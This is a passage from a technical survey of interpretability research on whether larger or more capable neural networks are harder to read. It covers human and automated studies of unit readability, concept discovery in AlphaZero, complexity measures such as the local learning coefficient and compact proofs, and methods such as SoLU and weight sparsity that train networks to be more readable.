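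Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images and chose the one that would activate the unit more. Guessing would score 50%. The task tests whether people can predict a unit's behaviour, but not whether they can describe it.

The researchers tested nine image networks. For the main comparison, they randomly chose 84 units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. The networks ranged in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B). Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

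People scored about 80% on every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to read. When the researchers replaced the example images with synthetic ones designed to activate a unit, people did worse on every network, and their scores tended to be lower on the more accurate networks.

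Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the most extreme in the dataset. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to read at the extremes did not reliably stay readable with the less extreme images. A person who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may know little about how it responds to others.

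This is good evidence against a general rise in readability among modern image networks, at least for single units. It doesn't test the rise that Olah thought he saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1, because InceptionV1 was the earliest network in the study. Bau and colleagues' concept counts give his impression some support, since ResNet and DenseNet had more units that matched concepts than AlexNet did. The study also covers only a thirteen-fold range in parameters and would miss features that lie along combinations of units.

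### Seventy million units

Testing people on nine networks cost about $12,000. To cover more, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program do the same task. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of example images E. The examples that activate the unit are E₊ and those that don't are E₋, and the two test images are q₊ and q₋. The program computes

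D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)].

Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the activating examples and 0.40 to the others, while q₋ has 0.45 and 0.50. Then D = 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. Because D is positive, the program is more likely to choose the correct image. A formula converts D into the probability of a correct choice, and the unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks.

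The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores for individual units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to be less readable, with a correlation of −0.5 to −0.6. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above chance.

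Wider layers were more readable, especially among convolutional and linear layers. This fits the idea that extra units reduce superposition, although width also tends to vary with other things, such as a layer's depth. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest making networks more readable by widening layers instead of adding more. Size may therefore be too crude a variable for plotting readability, because two networks can have the same number of parameters but very different widths.

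The program also made it practical to follow one network through training. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 passes through ImageNet. Its units scored above chance before training began, apparently because many responded to colour. Their average score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, then declined over the rest of training while accuracy improved. In modular addition, by contrast, the network became easier to describe during the late clean-up phase of grokking.

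Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors that give quick gains, then later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. An early detector might respond to blue, for example, because blue makes a fish more likely. The units whose scores fell most seemed to fit this hypothesis.

The curve could account for falling readability in the best image classifiers, since they are already past human level, but not for the ResNet-50, which was easiest to read after one pass through the training data, when it had barely started to learn. A better defence of the curve is that the test gives higher scores to units whose most strongly activating images look alike. A unit for "things you might find in a kitchen" would respond to kettles, tiles and bowls of fruit. A person could easily say what it means, but image similarity would be a poor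 guide to it. Some of the decline may therefore come from features becoming more abstract, even if people could still understand them. Checking the program's scores against people's doesn't settle this, because the participants also had only images to compare.

### A better network or a better tool?

Both studies read every network in the same way, so the differences they found come from the networks themselves. Researchers had developed the standard method for making synthetic images mainly on GoogLeNet, which could have given that network an unfair advantage, so the 2023 study adjusted the method's main settings for each network.

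The two are easier to confuse in language models, where the tools have changed quickly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares two "lenses", tools that translate a direction inside a language model into the words it would favour in the output. A direction counts as readable if those words have something in common. The older logit lens translates directly, whereas the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. On a small Pythia model, the tuned lens gave higher readability scores, but it also gave higher scores for matrices of random numbers. Comparing the scores without this baseline would have greatly exaggerated the improvement. With either lens, most of the directions tested were no more readable than random ones, but a minority were much more readable.

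Automated labelling has changed too. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems are now the original method of Bills and colleagues and Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI that is about 150 times cheaper. If one group scored a small model with the first system and another scored a large model with the second, any difference between the models' scores could come entirely from the scoring system. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces further measures for image models, including how clear a component's common theme is and whether the component has several distinct meanings.

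A fair test of how size affects the readability of language models would use the same method at every size and include a random network at each. Heap and colleagues found that random networks can also get high label scores. Without the random networks for comparison, a rising score could mean only that larger networks preserve more of the structure already present in text.

Sparse autoencoders can make a network look more readable without changing it, but even this benefit is uncertain. In a first exploratory test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in readability between an image model's original units and the features from two kinds of autoencoder.

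Hubinger's doubt about the far end of the curve is also about the tools people have for reading models. If an AI assistant could explain an alien concept to a person, measured readability would rise even though the model itself had not changed.

### Past human level in chess

Chess is a good test case for models that have surpassed people, because programs have been stronger than any person for decades and experts have had centuries to develop their own concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

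McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, such as whether a player is in check and how safe the king is. Many of the concepts came from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions. They tested each layer at many points over a million training steps. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps and then improved rapidly. Probes on the trained network did much better than probes on the untrained one, so this structure came from training.

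Two concepts roughly followed the curve. As AlphaZero got stronger, the probes predicted Stockfish's score for threats more accurately at first, then less accurately. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, also became harder to predict from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero may have moved beyond human ideas, or it may have developed a better idea of threats that a strong player would recognise. A probe for one fixed formula can't distinguish these possibilities.

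Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline across the layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but usually only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that strong play makes representations less like human thinking. However, they compared layers within one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. The last layers are used to rate a move, and they may discard descriptions of the board that are no longer needed for that.

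Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried instead to find concepts that people lack and teach them. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates them. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, the method finds

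the v with the smallest Σᵢ|vᵢ| such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

Minimising the sum of absolute values keeps most entries of v at zero. Other versions of the method find concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, and no version requires anyone to name a concept first.

The researchers then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if another AI system improved at suitable positions after seeing examples of it, and as new if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. In one example, most players would capture on the side of the board where the enemy king is weak and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

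Four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of positions. They then studied its solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and the average rose from 24% to about 46%. The percentages are consistent with only 12 to 16 positions per round, so one position could change a score by 6 to 8 points, and the fourth player's gain could be one extra correct answer. Practice or a slightly easier second set might also explain some of the improvement. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says only that the results "suggest an improvement".

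Judging by their comments, the grandmasters understood and appreciated the plans. But the researchers found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, and could describe the one in the queen example only roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A player could use such a concept to predict moves without being able to state it, so it meets only half of the definition of readable. Many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. The concepts were less alien than one might expect from Olah's curve, perhaps partly because the researchers had kept only those that another learner could pick up.

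The experiment shows that people, or at least exceptional players, can partly understand some knowledge beyond the human level. It cannot show whether readability falls beyond that level, because the researchers taught concepts from only one version of AlphaZero. Testing this would require applying the same method to weaker and stronger versions and counting how many of each one's concepts people could learn, including those that the teachability filter would have removed.

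## Does any theory predict when an interpretation becomes simpler?

The units of a ResNet-50 became less readable over most of its training, while the modular-addition network ended up with a method that can be written in a few lines. Researchers learned both facts by examining the networks, but with an adequate theory they could have predicted them.

A theory that predicts when an interpretation becomes simpler would take as inputs whatever determines the outcome of training. Simon and colleagues list the architecture, the data, the task as expressed in the loss, and the learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. Engineers can inspect all of these, and can record every weight and activation during training. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is that these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

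The output would be a length. Fix a language for writing explanations and a tolerance ε, and define

L(ε) = the length of the shortest explanation that matches the network's internal workings with error at most ε.

The explanation has to match the network's internal workings because "it adds numbers modulo 113" would otherwise explain every network that gives the right sums. The tolerance is necessary because trained networks only approximate their algorithms. An explanation's length also depends on the language used. The modular-addition network has a short explanation for a reader who knows the Fourier transform, but a longer one for anyone who must first learn the mathematics. An explanation's lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of the instructions for translating between them, but for a human reader those instructions may be longer than the explanation.

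The theory would need to predict only the length of an explanation, since several explanations may fit equally well. If theorists could calculate L(ε) for larger and larger models, they could replace Olah's hand-drawn curve with a computed one.

No existing theory does this, but researchers have defined several related quantities:

| Candidate | What it measures | When researchers can calculate it |
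|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | complexity of the function from inputs to outputs | before training, using random weights |
| Local learning coefficient | how precisely a solution fixes the weights | after training |
| Mechanistic description length | bits needed to describe the parts each input uses | after training |
| Compact proofs | length of a proof that the network is accurate | after someone has an explanation |

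### Random weights and simple functions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to compute simpler functions than their capacity allows. It can arise before any training. Suppose a unit's only input is a switch x, which is 0 when off and 1 when on. The unit turns on when wx + b is positive, with w and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Its output depends on the sign of b when the switch is off and the sign of w + b when it is on. These signs differ only if w and b have opposite signs and w is larger in size, which happens a quarter of the time. "Always on" and "always off" therefore each have a probability of 3/8, while "copy the switch" and "reverse the switch" each have a probability of 1/8.

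In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran a larger version with seven switches, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. Across ten billion random settings of the weights, some functions came up repeatedly. Seven switches allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions, so if all were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The function ranked r by frequency made up close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) of the draws, or about 1.1% for the most common one. If the pattern extends to functions too rare to sample, the probabilities of all the functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

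The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression algorithm could shorten their lists of outputs. Probability also went with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, which is closer to the length of an explanation. Valle Pérez and colleagues account for the pattern with a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length of the shortest program that computes f. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The argument shows what form a bias must take if one exists, but does not prove that one exists. The extension to trained networks assumes that training picks roughly uniformly among the weights that fit the data.

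The strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the outputs of random two-input networks as greyscale pictures. They measured complexity partly by the average frequency of the waves that make up each picture, weighted by the waves' strength. ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at any depth and weight size, while networks with tanh or sine activations produced much busier pictures as depth or weights increased. Residual connections, which let activations skip a layer, made the functions simpler. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, made them more complex. They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its pictures looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even though gradient descent could train it.

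Complexity before training correlated strongly with complexity afterwards. This is the closest result to a prediction from architecture alone, but it concerns the complexity of the function, and readability can behave differently. Width had no effect on complexity in these experiments, but in the toy model of superposition it determines how many features must share a unit. Teney and colleagues also give modular arithmetic as an example of a complex function, because its output keeps jumping back to zero as the inputs grow. Using frequency to predict readability would therefore have wrongly placed the modular-addition network among the hardest to read.

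### How precisely must the weights be set?

Teney and colleagues explain that complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws rarely produce. The local learning coefficient measures this precision. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises minimum description length as choosing the hypothesis H that minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. For a network, |D:H| is the total cross-entropy loss. |H| is harder to define, because writing out every weight in full wastes bits on digits that make no difference.

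Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a solution w* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, the volume in the simplest case follows

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In other cases there is an extra factor, a power of log 1/ε.)

Suppose two networks each have one weight, w, and a solution at w = 0. The first has loss w², which is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/2). The second has loss w⁴, which is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/4).

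| Loss | V(ε) | λ | V at ε = 0.0001 | V at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

If the weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, specifying it closely enough takes λ log₂(1/ε) bits. At ε = 0.0001, that is 6.6 bits for w² and 3.3 bits for w⁴. Each halving of ε adds half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

Steepness does not affect λ. With a loss of 100w², the interval is ten times narrower at every tolerance, which adds a constant 3.3 bits, but the exponent is still 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If a model has d weights and its loss is bowl-shaped in all of them, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many redundant weights, so their λ can be far lower than d/2.

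In Bayesian statistics, the coefficient λ does help predict when the preferred solution will change. After n examples, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest value of approximately nL + λ log n, where L is its loss. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 10 lower than another, but its loss is 0.001 higher. The formula favours the simpler solution until there are about 117,000 examples, and then the more accurate one. A theory of readability would need to predict switching points like this. But the prediction requires knowing both coefficients, and networks are trained by gradient descent, which is a different procedure from Bayesian statistics.

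For real networks, researchers estimate λ after training by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller training batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks had almost no training error.

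In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the coefficient to description length. They prove that one can send a dataset by first sending a model and then the data, with an overhead of λ log n to leading order. They also compressed language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that models with higher estimated coefficients were harder to compress. When they compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer, so this agreement is also useful evidence that the estimates are meaningful.

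*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures a related volume. Its method can treat weights as equivalent when they give nearly the same output probabilities, instead of the same loss, so researchers can also use it on networks far from a minimum.

A short code for the weights may still be unreadable. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights. This is sensible for a measure of complexity, which shouldn't depend on superficial differences in how someone writes a model. But a rotation that the next layer undoes also leaves λ the same, and Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet that rotation can make far fewer units match a concept.

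### Measuring mechanisms directly

Two other approaches try to measure the mechanism instead of the function or the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into components. The paper defines the network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the total description length of the network's behaviour, per data point, over the training data.

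A simplified example shows how such a definition can pick out a natural division. Suppose a network has 100,000 weights of 8 bits each, which form 100 mechanisms of 1,000 weights, and each input uses five of them. To describe what happens to one input, we list the components it uses and the weights inside them:

| Division | Bits for weights | Bits for names | Total per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 800,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
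| 100 mechanisms | 40,000 | 33 | 40,033 |
| 100,000 single weights | 40,000 | 83,000 | 123,000 |

With one large component, we have to describe many weights that the input does not use. If each weight is its own component, we spend most of the bits naming components. The description is shortest when the components match the network's mechanisms.

This description length is a better candidate for the "shortest explanation" than the complexity of the function, because networks with the same outputs can have different description lengths. In practice, the method has to estimate which components the network uses on each input, and it replaces the ideal objective with an approximation that is easier to optimise. The definition also depends on the data, so the same weights could divide into different mechanisms on another dataset. Most importantly, the method applies to an already trained network,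 so it would yield predictions only if theorists could show that training tends to keep this description length low.

Compact proofs test an explanation that someone already has. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as writing a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A more faithful explanation allows a higher bound, and a simpler one needs less computation to check. Researchers can therefore score how faithful and simple an explanation is without relying on their impressions.

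Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers with one attention layer, trained to return the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, finding the exact accuracy by testing every input takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) tests. If we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, then ideally we need only check that it attends more to the larger number in each of 2,016 pairs, and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.

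Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs in this way. The main obstacle was "structureless errors", their term for small deviations from the supposed mechanism that follow no pattern. If there are 100 such deviations of 0.1, each as likely to help the right answer as to hurt it, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof will fail. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with estimates of typical behaviour.

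They also could not shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies, and their transformers lacked some standard components of language models. A long proof may mean that the network has no simple mechanism or that it has one nobody has found yet, so the method gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation.

### From a simple function to a readable mechanism

A complete description of a mechanism can be used to compute the mechanism's function, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that function. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about broad competence relies on this limit.

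But a network can compute a simple function with a long mechanism. For addition modulo 113, it could store the answer to each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums separately. It would compute the same function as the network that uses trigonometry, but a faithful explanation would have to list the answers. The two skull networks differ in a similar way, since only one has orderly parts. Simplicity bias cannot explain such a difference, because it depends only on the function. A theorist would need to show that training tends to find a short mechanism for a simple function.

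A short mechanism may also make no sense to people, as the hash function illustrates. There is some reason to hope that short mechanisms are usually easier to understand than that. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* cites experiments in which human learning fits the principle of the shortest description, for example when people learn new words from very few examples. But participants in such experiments choose among ideas they can already express, so the evidence doesn't show that they could follow a short description written in a network's own terms.

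### A prediction tested on people

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) derived a prediction about readability from theory and checked it against human data. They studied feature visualisations, which are synthetic images designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Such an image shows roughly where a unit's activation peaks, so they analysed how much one can infer about a function from its highest and lowest points.

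Two units that each take a single number between 0 and 1 can both have their lowest activation at an input of 0.2 and their highest at 0.8, yet respond differently in between. For example, one could stay at its minimum until 0.5 and then rise, while the other has already reached its maximum by 0.5. A method that uses only the extremes would interpret both units the same way, so it cannot be right about both.

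Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a neural network's highest and lowest outputs, and the inputs that produce them, does not in general guarantee correct predictions for other inputs. This is true even of functions that only rise. The extremes are enough for a straight-line function of one input, because two points determine a line. The researchers took these results to suggest that simpler units should be easier to interpret from synthetic images.

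They tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using the readability scores that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected from people. For each unit, they started with 20 natural images that activated it strongly and changed each image in 512 small steps to activate the unit more. At each step, they recorded the gradient, the direction in which the activation rises fastest. In a perfectly linear unit the gradient never changes direction, so a small angle between successive gradients means that the unit is close to linear near that image.

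Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret. Across 84 units, the Spearman rank correlation between angle and readability was −0.36 (p = 0.001). This is a modest effect, accounting for about an eighth of the variation in the rankings, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to −0.53.

The result also depends on how one measures linearity. The correlation weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included all 512 steps. They calculated it for many path lengths, which can produce a strong correlation by chance. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had almost no correlation with readability (r = 0.02, p = 0.86). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence "very preliminary".

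Even a stronger correlation would leave most of the problem unsolved, because the researchers had to measure each unit's linearity after training. Their theorems cover worst cases, so they don't show how often training produces units that mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues note that finding out would require a detailed understanding of which networks training produces from realistic data, and would also settle some very large open problems in learning theory.

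### Two open directions

Simon and colleagues list two of these problems among the open directions for a theory of deep learning. One is whether deep networks tend to learn the least complex of the functions with low loss, under some precise measure of complexity. They suggest Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and weight size as candidate measures, and ask when networks minimise the measure exactly and when only approximately. They also ask whether this minimisation produces the sparse features and circuits studied in interpretability research. If it does, theorists could derive those features and circuits from the data and the complexity measure.

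Later work has advanced the mathematics but not settled the question. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) reviews cases in which gradient descent from small starting weights favours sparse or low-rank solutions, and suggests that deep networks may favour more complicated structures not yet identified. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) notes that it is often unclear how existing measures of a deep network's complexity are related, and proposes a family of function spaces to unify several of them. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims in its title that two measures of complexity are equal. Even if they are, training may not reach the minimum, as Súkeník and colleagues found with neural collapse.

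The other open direction is to define features, circuits and mechanisms mathematically. Simon and colleagues also want to connect features to the distinction between "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features barely change from their random start, and "rich" training, in which they change substantially. Lazy training is much easier to analyse, but Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about it may explain why a very wide network reaches a good solution without explaining how the network learns features.

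Barez and colleagues formally define a circuit as part of a graph that represents the network's computation. The graph's nodes are either features or components such as attention layers. A circuit is therefore defined only as precisely as its nodes are, and features still lack a formal definition.

Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve their open directions within the next decade. They expect a mathematical theory of training to be too low-level to explain, on its own, what features mean to people. They propose that interpretability researchers find regularities, such as the Fourier features in networks that do arithmetic, and that theorists explain why training produces them.

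## Can a network be trained to be readable, and at what cost?

Researchers can test whether a task requires a network to have readable components by changing how the network is trained, even without a theory of training. If the components become less readable and the network performs as well as before, the task did not require readable components. The same method can show that a task did not require unreadable components, if the change makes them more readable and performance holds.

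### Penalising units that detect classes

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the loss of image classifiers to control how strongly units favour particular classes. Let μ₁ be a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ its average for all the other classes. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the unit's selectivity is

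(μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂).

A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. The networks then trained on

loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity,

so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

Without the extra term, ResNet-18 networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of new images correctly on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was a third of its usual level, and accuracy was about the same as without the term. ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more. Even the smallest reward lowered the ResNet-18 networks' accuracy, and the largest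 cut it to about 25%.

The penalty could have rotated the network's class detectors out of line with single units without removing them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so rotation does not explain the result. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before. This makes sense because the readout depends on the classes being separable there.

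The experiment shows that image classifiers don't need single units that detect classes, but it is weaker evidence about readable units in general. Six of the ten CIFAR10 classes are animals, so a unit that was equally active for every animal and inactive otherwise would be easy to read but have a selectivity of only 0.29. The heaviest penalties would remove most of these animal detectors. A curve detector could score close to zero, so the same penalties could leave it intact.

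### An activation function that favours single units

Engineers can also change the activation function, which is what makes a layer's axes special in the first place. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed one to discourage features from spreading across units:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, giving much larger shares to larger numbers. Multiplying each number by its share turns the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own unit keeps almost all of its strength. A feature spread evenly over four units, such as (2, 2, 2, 2), starts at the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long.

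Elhage and colleagues trained language models with and without SoLU, ranging from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers then judged 60 units from each model without knowing which model each unit came from. For each unit, they spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable units from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers do not know why the increase was smaller, but the concepts in larger models may take longer than two minutes to recognise.

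SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard spread, removed almost all of this loss in performance. But when SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many units, normalisation can enlarge it again. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The unit's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before it. This informal check suggests that the model still used mixed features, which someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation would miss.

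SoLU therefore made some features easier to read while hiding others. The percentages may also overstate the gain in readability, because the judges saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure for this reason. They consider the results circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU discouraged mixed features and recovered when normalisation allowed them.

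### Setting most weights to zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between units instead. They trained transformers on Python code in the following way:

1. Start with every weight free to vary, and take an ordinary training step.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
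3. Repeat, keeping fewer weights each time until the matrix reaches its target, usually halfway through training.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. Having so few connections makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one for each unit and each channel that carries information between layers. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of parts left on. Switching a part off fixed its activation at its average on ordinary text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability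 of about 86% for the right token.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model with a similar loss on the training text. A model can therefore have far more compact circuits and still predict text about as well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. A small circuit is not necessarily readable, so the researchers also spent about a day on each of three circuits, trying to understand it by hand.

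The simplest one closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (units or channels) and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Two units in the first layer read the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
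2. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A positive value favours a closing double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies the "values" of those that match. Here the first unit provides the key and the second provides the value. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the nine that the task uses, so someone could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task.

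Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer. If the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for other tokens, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model made this mistake, so their description of the circuit predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs, as the definition of readable requires.

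### What sparsity costs

Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more possible positions for the same number of connections. So the trade-off between capability and readability is not fixed. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to preserve readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in 2026.

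The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On one widely used chip, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the other circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

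Sparse activations may be a cheaper route. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories. Each layer of their main model had 8,192 ordinary units outside attention, but only the eight most active could pass on a signal for any one token. They scored a language model's labels for 100 of the units with the same kind of test as for sparse autoencoders, in which guessing scores 0.5:

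| Model | Units per layer | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 0.87 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.61 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.67 |

Extra width alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. The sparse model needed eight times as many units as a dense one with the same loss, but within the range tested, cutting the number of active units from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times the width. The models were all very small and used the same random seed, and overly broad labels can score well here too.

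### Are the small circuits faithful?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues using models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then used the pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the method had apparently assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

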